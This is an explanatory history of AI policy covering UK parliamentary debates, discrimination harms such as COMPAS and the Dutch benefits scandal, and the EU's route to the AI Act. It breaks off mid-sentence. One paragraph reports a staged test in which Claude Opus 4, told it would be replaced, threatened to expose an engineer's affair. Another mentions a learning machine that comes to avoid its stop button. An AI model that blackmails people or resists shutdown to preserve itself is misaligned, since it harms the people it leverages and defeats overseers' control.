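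Definitions are important in a treaty. In Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), one speaker cited the nuclear agreement of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention as models. Those agreements dealt with weapons that already existed and inspectors could recognise. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a moratorium would have to forbid a step towards it, such as training a model above a certain size or ability, and governments would have to agree on the limit.

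The same speaker repeated a better precedent, the Warnock committee, which Baroness Harding had raised earlier that week and the institutes had proposed to MPs ten years earlier. The speaker credited Warnock with setting a standard for fertility treatment long before science made it possible. In fact, the first baby conceived by IVF was born in 1978, four years before the committee started, but the claim holds for embryo research. The committee recommended in 1984 that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory beyond 14 days, and scientists did not get close to that limit until 2016. The rule worked because it was ready early and easy to check. Advocates of a moratorium can be early only if Fairfax's estimate of five years is too short, and they still need a limit that is as easy to check.

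Other speakers wanted something less drastic. Lovkush's *A pause on superintelligent AI?* reprints a speech by one who pointed out that the AI Security Institute could test models only because companies had agreed to let it. The speaker wanted the government to consult on giving the institute legal powers to demand access. Those powers would create a binding duty, the fifth step on the scale, without anyone having to define superintelligence first.

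The Bishop of Hereford told the House that early examples of "super AI" had put their own survival first and threatened to blackmail their programmers. The models were not superintelligent, and the threats came in staged tests. In one that Anthropic reported in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 played an office assistant at a fictional company. It read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so the result does not show what such a model would do in an ordinary office. Still, the model treated its own survival as a means to an end, as Bostrom had predicted from theory. MPs in 2016 had seen such behaviour only in films.

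The largest change was in the evidence available to Parliament. In 2016 the warnings rested on surveys, arguments and the reputations of Hawking and Musk. Ten years later peers could cite laboratory tests, requests from the developers, and the head of MI5, the domestic security service. A House of Lords Library briefing, prepared for a parliamentary question, quoted his warning about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Roman Yampolskiy, who had accused AI researchers of denying the risk, appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

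Better evidence had not settled the question of timing by 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026) records Lord Ranger telling the Lords that most experts expected "artificial general intelligence—the singularity" between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". He conflated AGI with the singularity, as people had for decades. Cotton-Barratt had given MPs nearly the same dates in 2016 as a reason to start work, but Ranger, with ten fewer years to go, used them as a reason to turn to the needs of small British companies.

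## How discrimination, privacy and other present harms came to lead AI policy

When the Lords committee called AI's real risks "mundane" in April 2018, lawmakers elsewhere were already acting on some of them. Journalists and researchers had begun to count particular systems' mistakes and find the people those mistakes harmed. Most of those systems fell under existing laws on discrimination, privacy or policing. People who warned about superintelligence had surveys and arguments, but no system they could test or victims they could identify.

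### A risk score in Florida

Many American courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2014 the Attorney General, Eric Holder, warned that the scores might be adding to unfairness in the courts and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, but ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated them in 2016. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains ProPublica's method. The White House cited the investigation in its report that October.

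COMPAS is a score from 1 to 10 that the company Northpointe sold to courts. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They kept only the people scored before trial and were able to check whether 7,214 of them were arrested for a new crime within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

The score was right about equally often for black and white defendants, but its errors differed by race. Among people with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants.

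Northpointe rejected the charge of bias and relied on a different definition of fairness. Of the people COMPAS rated higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend, so a high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Both sides had their arithmetic right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2016 why they could disagree:

F = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × (1 − M)

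F is the share of people without a new arrest whom the score wrongly flags, and p is the share of the group that reoffends. V is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and M is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. In the Broward data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If V and M had equalled the overall average in both groups, F would still have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. When p differs between groups, an imperfect score cannot be fair in both senses, so somebody has to decide which error matters more. The data also measure reoffending by arrests, so if police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, p partly reflects that policing.

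Lawmakers acted before experts had settled this. James Vacca, a New York City councillor, said the investigation had inspired his bill on algorithms, according to ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms*. His first draft would have made city agencies publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. The mayor's office objected that this would endanger privacy and cybersecurity. In December 2017, 19 months after the investigation appeared, the council unanimously passed a weaker version that set up a task force to study the systems. Some task force members later complained that the city would not tell them which systems it used. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) published its report in November 2019.

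Congress was even slower. Present harms led the agenda in Washington, but proposals to address them often got no further than a bill. In April 2019 three Democrats proposed an Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required companies to find and fix biased algorithms. In *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), Senator Ron Wyden's office gave the role of algorithms in decisions to send people to jail as one reason for the bill. The sponsors were still trying in September 2023, when Wyden's office (2023) announced a new version.

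### Faces that software misread

Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at MIT when she found that some software could not detect her face unless she wore a white mask. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries had many women in parliament and together had a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist made the final rating of each face's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

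| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The programs were right about 88% to 94% of all the faces, so a company could have hidden these gaps by reporting only the average. To check whether poorer photographs from some African parliaments explained the result, the researchers looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of good quality and included many people of both skin types. They found the same pattern there, and every face Microsoft's program got wrong was that of a darker-skinned woman.

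The test measured how well software guesses a person's sex, but police use software to recognise who a person is, which is a different task. Direct evidence on recognition came in December 2019, after the first bans had passed, when the government's standards institute, NIST, published tests of 189 algorithms. In one-to-one matching, many of them produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

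Buolamwini was the first witness at a House committee hearing on facial recognition on 22 May 2019. She gave the error rates and asked Congress to suspend police use of the technology (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2019). She also described a Brown University student who received death threats after face recognition wrongly linked the student to the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka.

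The chairman, Elijah Cummings, had walked with protesters in Baltimore in 2015 after Freddie Gray died at the hands of the police, and later learned that police had used face recognition to find and arrest people there. He thought they had probably scanned him too. Cummings was describing something from his own life, whereas British MPs had turned to the *Terminator* films in 2016 to describe a machine out of control. Jim Jordan, the senior Republican, compared face recognition to George Orwell's *1984* and agreed that the lack of regulation had to change.

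San Francisco had voted 8 to 1 eight days earlier to stop its police and other departments from using face recognition. The ordinance, as quoted by MeriTalk, said the technology would "exacerbate racial injustice". The digital rights group EFF gave the misidentification of women and people of colour as one reason for the ban, but said that accurate software would also be dangerous because the authorities could use it to track people in real time.

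Boston followed in June 2020 with a ban on city use of face recognition. Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020) contains the ordinance, which cites lower accuracy on African American and Asian American faces and lets anyone sue over a violation. Campus Safety Magazine's *Boston City Departments Can No Longer Use Facial Recognition* (2020) connected the ban to MIT's finding of error rates up to 35% for darker-skinned women. The police told the council that they did not use face recognition because it was unreliable, so the city gave up very little.

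Companies also changed course. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, notes in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that IBM left the face recognition business and Microsoft decided to withdraw its gender classifier. The group also credits the protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, and it is hard to say how much the study would have achieved without them. Congress never passed the suspension Buolamwini had asked for.

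### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case involved many more victims. Parents in the Netherlands pay for private daycare and claim part of the cost back from the state. The tax authority used a "risk classification model" to score claims by how likely they were to contain errors, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. People without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores, according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) concluded that this use of citizenship amounted to racial profiling.

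Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded money back, sometimes more than €100,000. The journalist Melissa Heikkila described one parent, a student with three children under six who thought her bill was a mistake. The bill took up nine years of her life, and at times her son went to school with a hole in his shoe. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* adds that couples separated and some parents died by suicide.

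The algorithm was only part of the cause. It helped choose whose claims to examine, but people made the accusations, and strict rules let them reclaim a year's benefits over a small error. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges for this. Even so, people in European debates cited the case mainly as a warning about algorithms.

The consequences were also unusually large. The government resigned in January 2021. That December the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million under existing privacy law. In May 2022 the government admitted that institutional racism in part of the tax administration was the root cause of the scandal, according to *The Dutch childcare benefit scandal, institutional racism and algorithms*, a question to the European Commission from Delbos-Corfield, Castaldo and other members of the European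 Parliament.

Drawing a lesson for all governments, the Dutch digitalisation minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, called for "clear prohibitions and duties" and recommended a Dutch method for assessing how an algorithm affects human rights (*Toespraak Alexandra van Huffelen, 30 maart 2022, Brussel*, 2022). Against Child Trafficking's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe over risks* reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who was helping to negotiate the European AI Act, wanted to make such assessments compulsory. The final Act requires public bodies and some companies to carry them out before using certain high-risk systems.

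Governments have been slower to change their own practices. Four years after the Dutch government resigned, The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reported that agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia were still using AI to look for benefit fraud, with systems that appeared to single out certain groups.

### What a measured harm gave lawmakers

Lawmakers acted on present harms only after someone outside government had counted the errors and said whom they affected. Risk scores were already in use when Holder asked for a study, and the Sentencing Commission still did nothing. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) observed more broadly that incidents of discrimination, secrecy or surveillance had driven changes in AI policy. One of their examples was the resistance to an algorithm that Britain used to process visa applications.

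Public authorities also had the power to act on these cases. A city council can order its police department to stop using a product, and a data protection authority can fine a tax office. Nobody had that kind of power over a superintelligence, because it did not exist. The people most worried about it were asking for research instead of bans, so even a councillor who agreed with all of Bostrom's book would have had nothing useful to put to a vote.

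Lawmakers reasonably cared that the evidence for present harms was stronger than the evidence for risks from superintelligence. But relying on this kind of evidence favours harms that happen often and leave survivors. Researchers could calculate an error rate for COMPAS because thousands of people had risk scores and later criminal records. Loss of control to a superintelligence might happen only once, so a legislature that waits for an equally good measurement will get it too late.

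### What the ethics guidelines counted

From about 2016, companies, governments and professional bodies published large numbers of principles for AI. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) sorted the contents of 84 such documents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. None of the eleven principles was specifically about superintelligence or loss of control, though concerns about either could have come under avoiding harm.

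Thilo Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 of the more prominent AI ethics guidelines, including the 2016 White House report. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in about 80% of them. He found that the guidelines rarely or never discussed the danger of a malevolent AGI, machine consciousness or the political abuse of AI.

Larger or more selective samples give much the same ranking. *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard (2020), found fairness in all 36 of its documents and privacy in 97%. About a third asked developers to consider long-term effects, but that category covered distant consequences of any kind. *Worldwide AI ethics*, by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues (2023), reviewed 200 documents. More than four-fifths mentioned transparency, again the most common principle, and about three-quarters mentioned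 fairness.

These counts are good evidence of what people writing about AI ethics thought respectable to include, but weaker evidence about governments, which wrote only 18 of the 84 documents in the 2019 study. The counts also give a passing phrase the same weight as a chapter, and they depend on which documents were chosen. Hagendorff's 22 included the Asilomar principles, which mention existential risk, and several reports from the AI Now Institute, which was set up to study AI's social effects.

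*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022) compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four presented AI as inevitable and enormously disruptive. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a study of the World Health Organization's work on AI, uses a distinction between "strong" narratives, which include superintelligence and claims that AI will transform society, and "weak" ones about specific applications. The research that proposed the distinction had found a "remarkable ambivalence" between the two in policy documents. Governments could expect AI to change nearly everything and still assume that people would stay in charge of it. Britain's 2021 strategy, with its sentence about non-aligned AGI, was a rare exception.

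### The argument that superintelligence is a distraction

Some people thought superintelligence was getting too much attention even when governments were doing almost nothing about it. The best-known early version of this argument was *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, by the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford, published in The New York Times on 25 June 2016. Crawford wrote that warnings about the singularity from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and she called the warnings a distraction from problems AI was already causing. Her examples included the month-old COMPAS findings and the photo software that had labelled black people as gorillas.

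Crawford also noted that the people worrying most loudly about superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom a machine that outranked everyone might seem the biggest threat. People who already faced discrimination had more immediate reasons to be afraid. This explains why someone might notice one danger before another, but the same argument would apply to a rich man's fear of climate change, and it doesn't show whether the less noticed danger is real.

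Twelve days after the article appeared, Crawford co-chaired a White House workshop in New York on the near-term social and economic effects of AI. The AI Now Institute grew out of that workshop.

One version of the distraction argument is that officials have limited time and foundations have limited money, so attention to extinction leaves less for problems such as bail hearings. Another version is about motive. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature said that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. This version fits the record before 2023 poorly, because companies passed up good opportunities to use superintelligence to avoid regulation. In 2016 DeepMind left it out of its submission to the White House, and the US Chamber of Commerce mocked the idea.

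Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought stories about superintelligence were important, but even they thought these stories might draw people away from pressing issues. One said that such stories make AGI very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean AGI poses the greatest risk.

Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who had asked both the White House and Parliament for a body devoted to the long term, replied to Nature in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023). He asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. He thought good regulation had to deal with both, and that limited resources were a reason to study them together, since separate groups would waste effort.

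Price also argued that anyone who dismisses the danger has to be extremely sure, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before someone should look into it. He compared this with an emergency room, where doctors accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so much worse. He also recalled the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. As a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that could threaten humanity, he suggested the risk in commercial aviation, which he put at about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

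Price accepted that tiny probabilities of huge disasters could justify almost any demand, but said this did not apply to AI, because experts gave probabilities that were far from tiny. He makes a good case for investigating the risk. But he does not tell a legislator how to divide a week between that risk and a tax office that is ruining families now, so a narrower version of the scarcity argument still holds.

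Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepted that control was a real problem that developers must eventually solve, but openly argued that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. It reasoned that AGI was remote, which left plenty of time to work on control. If AGI arrives sooner than Brookings expected, putting present harms first could leave too little time for that work.

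### Testing for distraction

For years people argued over whether talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms, but neither side tested its view. Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three survey experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people online: 3,000 in the United States for the first experiment, 1,500 each in the United States and Britain for the second, and 4,800 in the United States for the third.

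Each participant in the main treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

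Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the frightening headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop fits Crawford's argument, but it fell just short of significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third, larger experiment, the difference was small, in the opposite direction, and could easily have been due to chance. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely.

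This is good evidence against a simple kind of distraction, in which worrying about one risk leaves people with less worry for others. But the participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments don't show what years of alarming news might do. They also measured concern, which a person can have about two risks at once, while a committee has limited time for hearings. Testing distraction among officials would require something like their diaries, hearing schedules or staff budgets from before and after a burst of interest in extinction.

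Grants give a rough indication of whether talk of extinction drew money away from work on AI's present harms. In August 2023, after a spring in which extinction was constantly in the news, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Funders did not abandon the field, though they might have given even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Time at summits looks scarcer than money. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, three of the four round tables on risk were about extreme dangers and one was about harms to society.

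None of this tests the reverse possibility, that present harms drew attention away from superintelligence before 2023. A study of public opinion suggests this but does not prove it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure. A politician who wanted to respond to voters' worries about AI would therefore have had little reason to start with superintelligence, even without any rivalry between the two camps.

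### Attempts to end the quarrel

By 2019 some researchers thought the division itself was harmful. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the Cambridge institutes that had given evidence to Parliament, published *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that January. They argued that the two groups needed each other, partly because early choices about a technology limit later ones. For example, a government that learns to inspect ordinary AI systems will have inspectors and legal powers when more dangerous ones arrive. If it lets companies refuse inspection, it may struggle to require it later.

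Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were part of the problem. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) separates four questions that the labels combine: how capable the AI is, how soon and for how long its effects will be felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Police surveillance with face recognition uses existing technology, but its effects on political freedom could last for generations. A superintelligence built in five years would be close in time, but many people would still call it a long-term concern because they find it speculative. Separating the questions makes it easier for people to see what they disagree about, though officials still have to decide which answers are right.

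Stix and Maas made the most practical proposal, an "incompletely theorized agreement", which is an idea they borrowed from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people support the same decision for different reasons and leave their deeper dispute unresolved. Stix and Maas thought it suited cases that need urgent action but where nobody can settle the dispute soon. For example, the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

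Stix and Maas warned that politicians might treat a divided field as a set of interest groups. In one of their examples, two prominent nanotechnology scientists, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, quarrelled publicly in 2003 over whether molecular manufacturing was possible. Congress passed its nanotechnology law the same year. Stix and Maas thought the quarrel had reduced the field to a caricature and made it miss a chance to work with politicians on responsible development. Their contrasting example was the scientists who opposed missile defences during the Cold War, who agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

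A civil rights lawyer and a researcher worried about extinction could both sign an agreement on independent testing and access for inspectors. An agreement that went further would face the same difficulty as the White House's 2016 claim that the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified.

Stix was well placed to promote the idea, since she was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI when she wrote the paper. But no government is known to have adopted any of the three proposals. Some later policies did address both sets of concerns, including President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias and privacy as well as tests of the most powerful models. That order followed ChatGPT and a year of public alarm, and officials could have combined the two simply to give each group something it had asked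 for. The two sides were still quarrelling when Nature published its editorial in June 2023, more than four years after Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had asked them to work together.

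## The European Union's path from robot rules to the AI Act

The European expert group that Stix coordinated also argued about superintelligence, in 2018 and 2019. The group drafted a warning about machines that might escape human control, then cut most of it. The European Parliament had already done much the same with a resolution on robots. European law eventually covered loss of control, but not by the means proposed in either text.

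### A sentence about the survival of the species

Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, wrote the Parliament's first draft on robots for its legal affairs committee in May 2016. The Parliament cannot propose laws, so the draft was a request that the European Commission, the EU's executive, propose them. The draft dealt mostly with who is liable when a learning machine causes damage that nobody could have foreseen. The press was more interested in its suggestion that the most advanced robots might one day have a legal status of their own.

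The draft opened with recitals, which give a text's reasons and have no legal force. In one of them, Delvaux (2016), in *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". In the same sentence, she added that if people did not prepare, this could challenge their ability to control their own creation and perhaps also "to ensure the survival of the species".

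Committee members proposed five changes to that sentence in October. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a list of 132 proposed amendments, prints them without reasons:

- Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, all liberals, wanted to delete the whole sentence.
- Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, kept the prediction about the next few decades and cut everything about control and survival.
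- Angel Dzhambazki wanted AI to be "closely monitored" where Delvaux had written "prepared for".
- Notis Marias thought AI might surpass people only "to some degree".
- Delvaux herself replaced the few decades with "a long-term perspective".

The European Parliament adopted the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017. In the adopted text, the sentence ends after the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". Because Delvaux's change had removed the date and the cut Voss wanted had removed the mention of danger, readers could no longer tell from the sentence why the prediction mattered.

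Judging by the other amendments, the members seem to have disliked grand predictions of any kind, including hopeful ones. Schaake and her colleagues also tried, unsuccessfully, to delete a recital about Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague. They proposed a new recital on the challenge of ensuring non-discrimination, due process and transparency when machines help make decisions, and the Parliament adopted it word for word. Several members, including Delvaux, also wanted to cut a promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, and it was removed.

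However, the requests for action on this subject became stronger. In her draft, Delvaux had asked for research programmes with "short-term verification" of their results. In the final resolution, the Parliament asked the Commission and national governments to stimulate research into possible long-term risks, and called it essential that people have control over intelligent machines "at all times". This is a recommendation, the third step on the scale of policy attention. But the Parliament had removed the explanation of why control might be hard to keep, and the next clause is about children and elderly people becoming attached to robots. The Parliament also softened Delvaux's call for a European agency for robotics and AI into a request that the Commission consider one, and the Commission did not set one up.

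### Fifty-two experts

In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI and gave it nine months to write ethics guidelines. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group had 52 members from 28 countries, and under its rules, it was to adopt documents by consensus if possible.

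One of the members was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented Europe's universities. In slides on the European Parliament's website, he counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. He counted only four philosophers among them. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta named Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM among the companies. They also counted lobby associations as industry, which brought its total to 26 members, exactly half the group.

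In December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which included a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns". In a bold-type warning at the top of the subsection, the group called the passage "highly controversial" among its members and asked the public for help. The subsection gave three examples: conscious AI, machines that make and act on their own moral judgments, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The group conceded that the probability might be very low, but said the harm could be very high.

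A footnote explained that human values could get lost as each self-improving AGI built a more powerful successor, even if the first designers had put those values in carefully. Bostrom had expected a capable machine to protect its goal, whereas the experts worried that even the right goal might not last. Designers would then have to choose a good goal and make sure it survives each redesign.

More than 500 people and organisations commented over the next six weeks. Smuha called AGI and artificial moral agents "the most blatant example" of a subject on which commenters disagreed, and said the group was divided in the same way. Some commenters thought the whole draft too optimistic, while others thought it too gloomy. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, complained of an "overall negative tone towards AI".

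The members argued about AGI until the last hour of their last meeting. According to Smuha, most accepted that somebody should assess long-term risks, but they could not agree that AGI was one. The final guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019 with a much shorter passage near the end.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Conscious AI, artificial moral agents and self-improving AGI, each with an explanation | A footnote listing AGI, conscious AI, moral agents, superintelligence and "transformative AI", without explanations |
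| How likely | Perhaps very unlikely, but possibly very harmful | Some members saw these as examples of long-term concerns, while many others thought them "unrealistic" |
| What to do | Spend resources on reducing uncertainty about long-term risks | Carry out "regular assessments" |

Superintelligence therefore appeared by name only in the version that played it down. The experts did not say who should carry out the assessments or how often. They spent the following year testing a checklist based on seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and fairness.

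### Metzinger's account and the replies

Metzinger immediately criticised the guidelines in a newspaper article, extracts from which appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said they ignored long-term risks, though he also thought them the best in the world on the subject. By "ethics washing" he meant that companies encourage long debates about ethics to delay binding laws.

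Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and proposed several, including autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and the use of face recognition to identify people. Metzinger said industry members then pressed to have the phrase "red lines" removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account and said the person mainly responsible was the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association, who declined to comment.

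The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was not a member, had helped Metzinger write some passages towards the end. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) reported that none of this work reached the final version, and agreed that industry used ethical debate to buy time. He knew first-hand that the text he worked on was left out, but he did not claim to have seen who removed it.

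Klöver and Fanta gave a different account of the long-term passage, reporting that two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to leave the group if it stayed in. Their article includes no reply from either. Floridi had agreed to join an ethics board at Google, which the company abandoned within days, but he had also argued publicly since 2016 that truly intelligent machines were implausible, so he had reason to oppose the passage without any company's influence.

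Few other members answered the charge in public. Andrea Renda, a policy researcher, defended the guidelines that week as "extremely ambitious". In *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence*, Renda (2019) stressed that organisations would test the principles in practice and disclosed that he was a member. Smuha came closest to a direct reply, writing that on the most disputed points, including AGI, members often did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. She added that no single interest could impose its views, because the group worked by consensus, and that every member (including Metzinger) signed although each had the right to publish a dissent.

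Smuha had reason to defend a process she had coordinated, and Metzinger had lost the argument. The published drafts show that somebody shortened the passage after an open disagreement, but not who did it or why. Klöver and Fanta overstate the change when they say that the section "disappeared completely", since a paragraph and a footnote remained. The charge of industry influence is more convincing for the red lines, which could have stopped companies from selling actual products, than for AGI, which nobody sold. Consensus protects every group from being outvoted, but it also has a drawback Smuha did not mention, which is that a few determined members have a good chance of removing a passage they cannot accept.

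The red lines partly survived in the final guidelines, which said that some rights, such as human dignity, can never be traded off, and that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists for a system, nobody should go ahead with it in that form. In June 2019 the same experts asked the Commission to explore binding rules on their "critical concerns".

### A law about intended uses

The Commission set out its plans for a law in a white paper in February 2020. It proposed strict requirements, including checks before sale, for high-risk AI, with risk judged partly by the sector using it. Metzinger and another ethicist from the expert group, Mark Coeckelbergh, objected in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that uses of AI "easily begin to drift". They warned that a product nobody had labelled high-risk could enter Europe freely and do harm somewhere unexpected.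 They also complained that they had learned of the white paper from the press. The Commission, however, calls the group's work "central" to its approach.

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. It would ban a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring by public authorities, so part of what Metzinger had wanted as red lines was in a proposed law two years later. The proposal had no equivalent of the long-term passage and did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

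The Commission had modelled the Act on European product safety law, which covers toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, a manufacturer declares what a product is for, works out what could go wrong in that use, and tests it before sale. The proposal's requirements for an AI system likewise depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider described in the instructions and advertising. A system was high-risk if it was a safety part of certain regulated products, or if its purpose was on a list covering eight areas, such as education, employment, policing and border control.

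This approach worked well for the harms that journalists and researchers had measured. A program that sorts job applications has a clear purpose, and an inspector can check whether it treats women fairly. But a large language model can sort applications, write advertisements and explain chemistry, and its maker may intend all of these uses or none in particular. OpenAI had released one such model, GPT-3, ten months before the proposal. The proposal would have given a company many duties if it sold a language model for hiring, but few if it sold the same model for writing advertisements. The Commission mentioned "pre-trained models" only to say that their suppliers should cooperate with the companies that build on them.

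Fears about superintelligence fitted even less well. Bostrom worried about a machine that does things nobody intended, and a law based on what people intend a machine to do will not cover that danger. The Commission would have been able to add new high-risk uses later, but only within the eight areas.

One provision came close to addressing loss of control over AI. It required that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. That rule is sensible for a machine that sorts job applications, but Orseau and Armstrong had studied a harder case in 2016, in which a learning machine comes to avoid the button. The Commission did not ask anyone to test for this.

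### How general-purpose models got in

National governments noticed the gap before the public did. The Future of Life Institute had pointed it out in 2021, and that November Slovenia, which was then chairing the governments' negotiations, proposed an article that would have exempted general-purpose AI systems until somebody gave them a high-risk purpose. France, which took over the chair in January 2022, proposed putting duties on the systems' makers instead. The governments agreed on a version of this on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they had done nearly all the work before it appeared. But they were still thinking about how a general system might end up in a hiring office or a hospital, and their text did not address loss of control.

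In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties to the draft AI Act for the makers of "foundation models", large models that others adapt for many uses. In November France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a young company that hoped to compete with American companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. In December negotiators settled on two levels of duty for the makers. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

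Every maker of a general-purpose model has to document it and respect copyright law. Makers of models with "systemic risk" also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. A systemic risk is one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

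The law presumes that a model belongs in the higher group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb gives the amount for a language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

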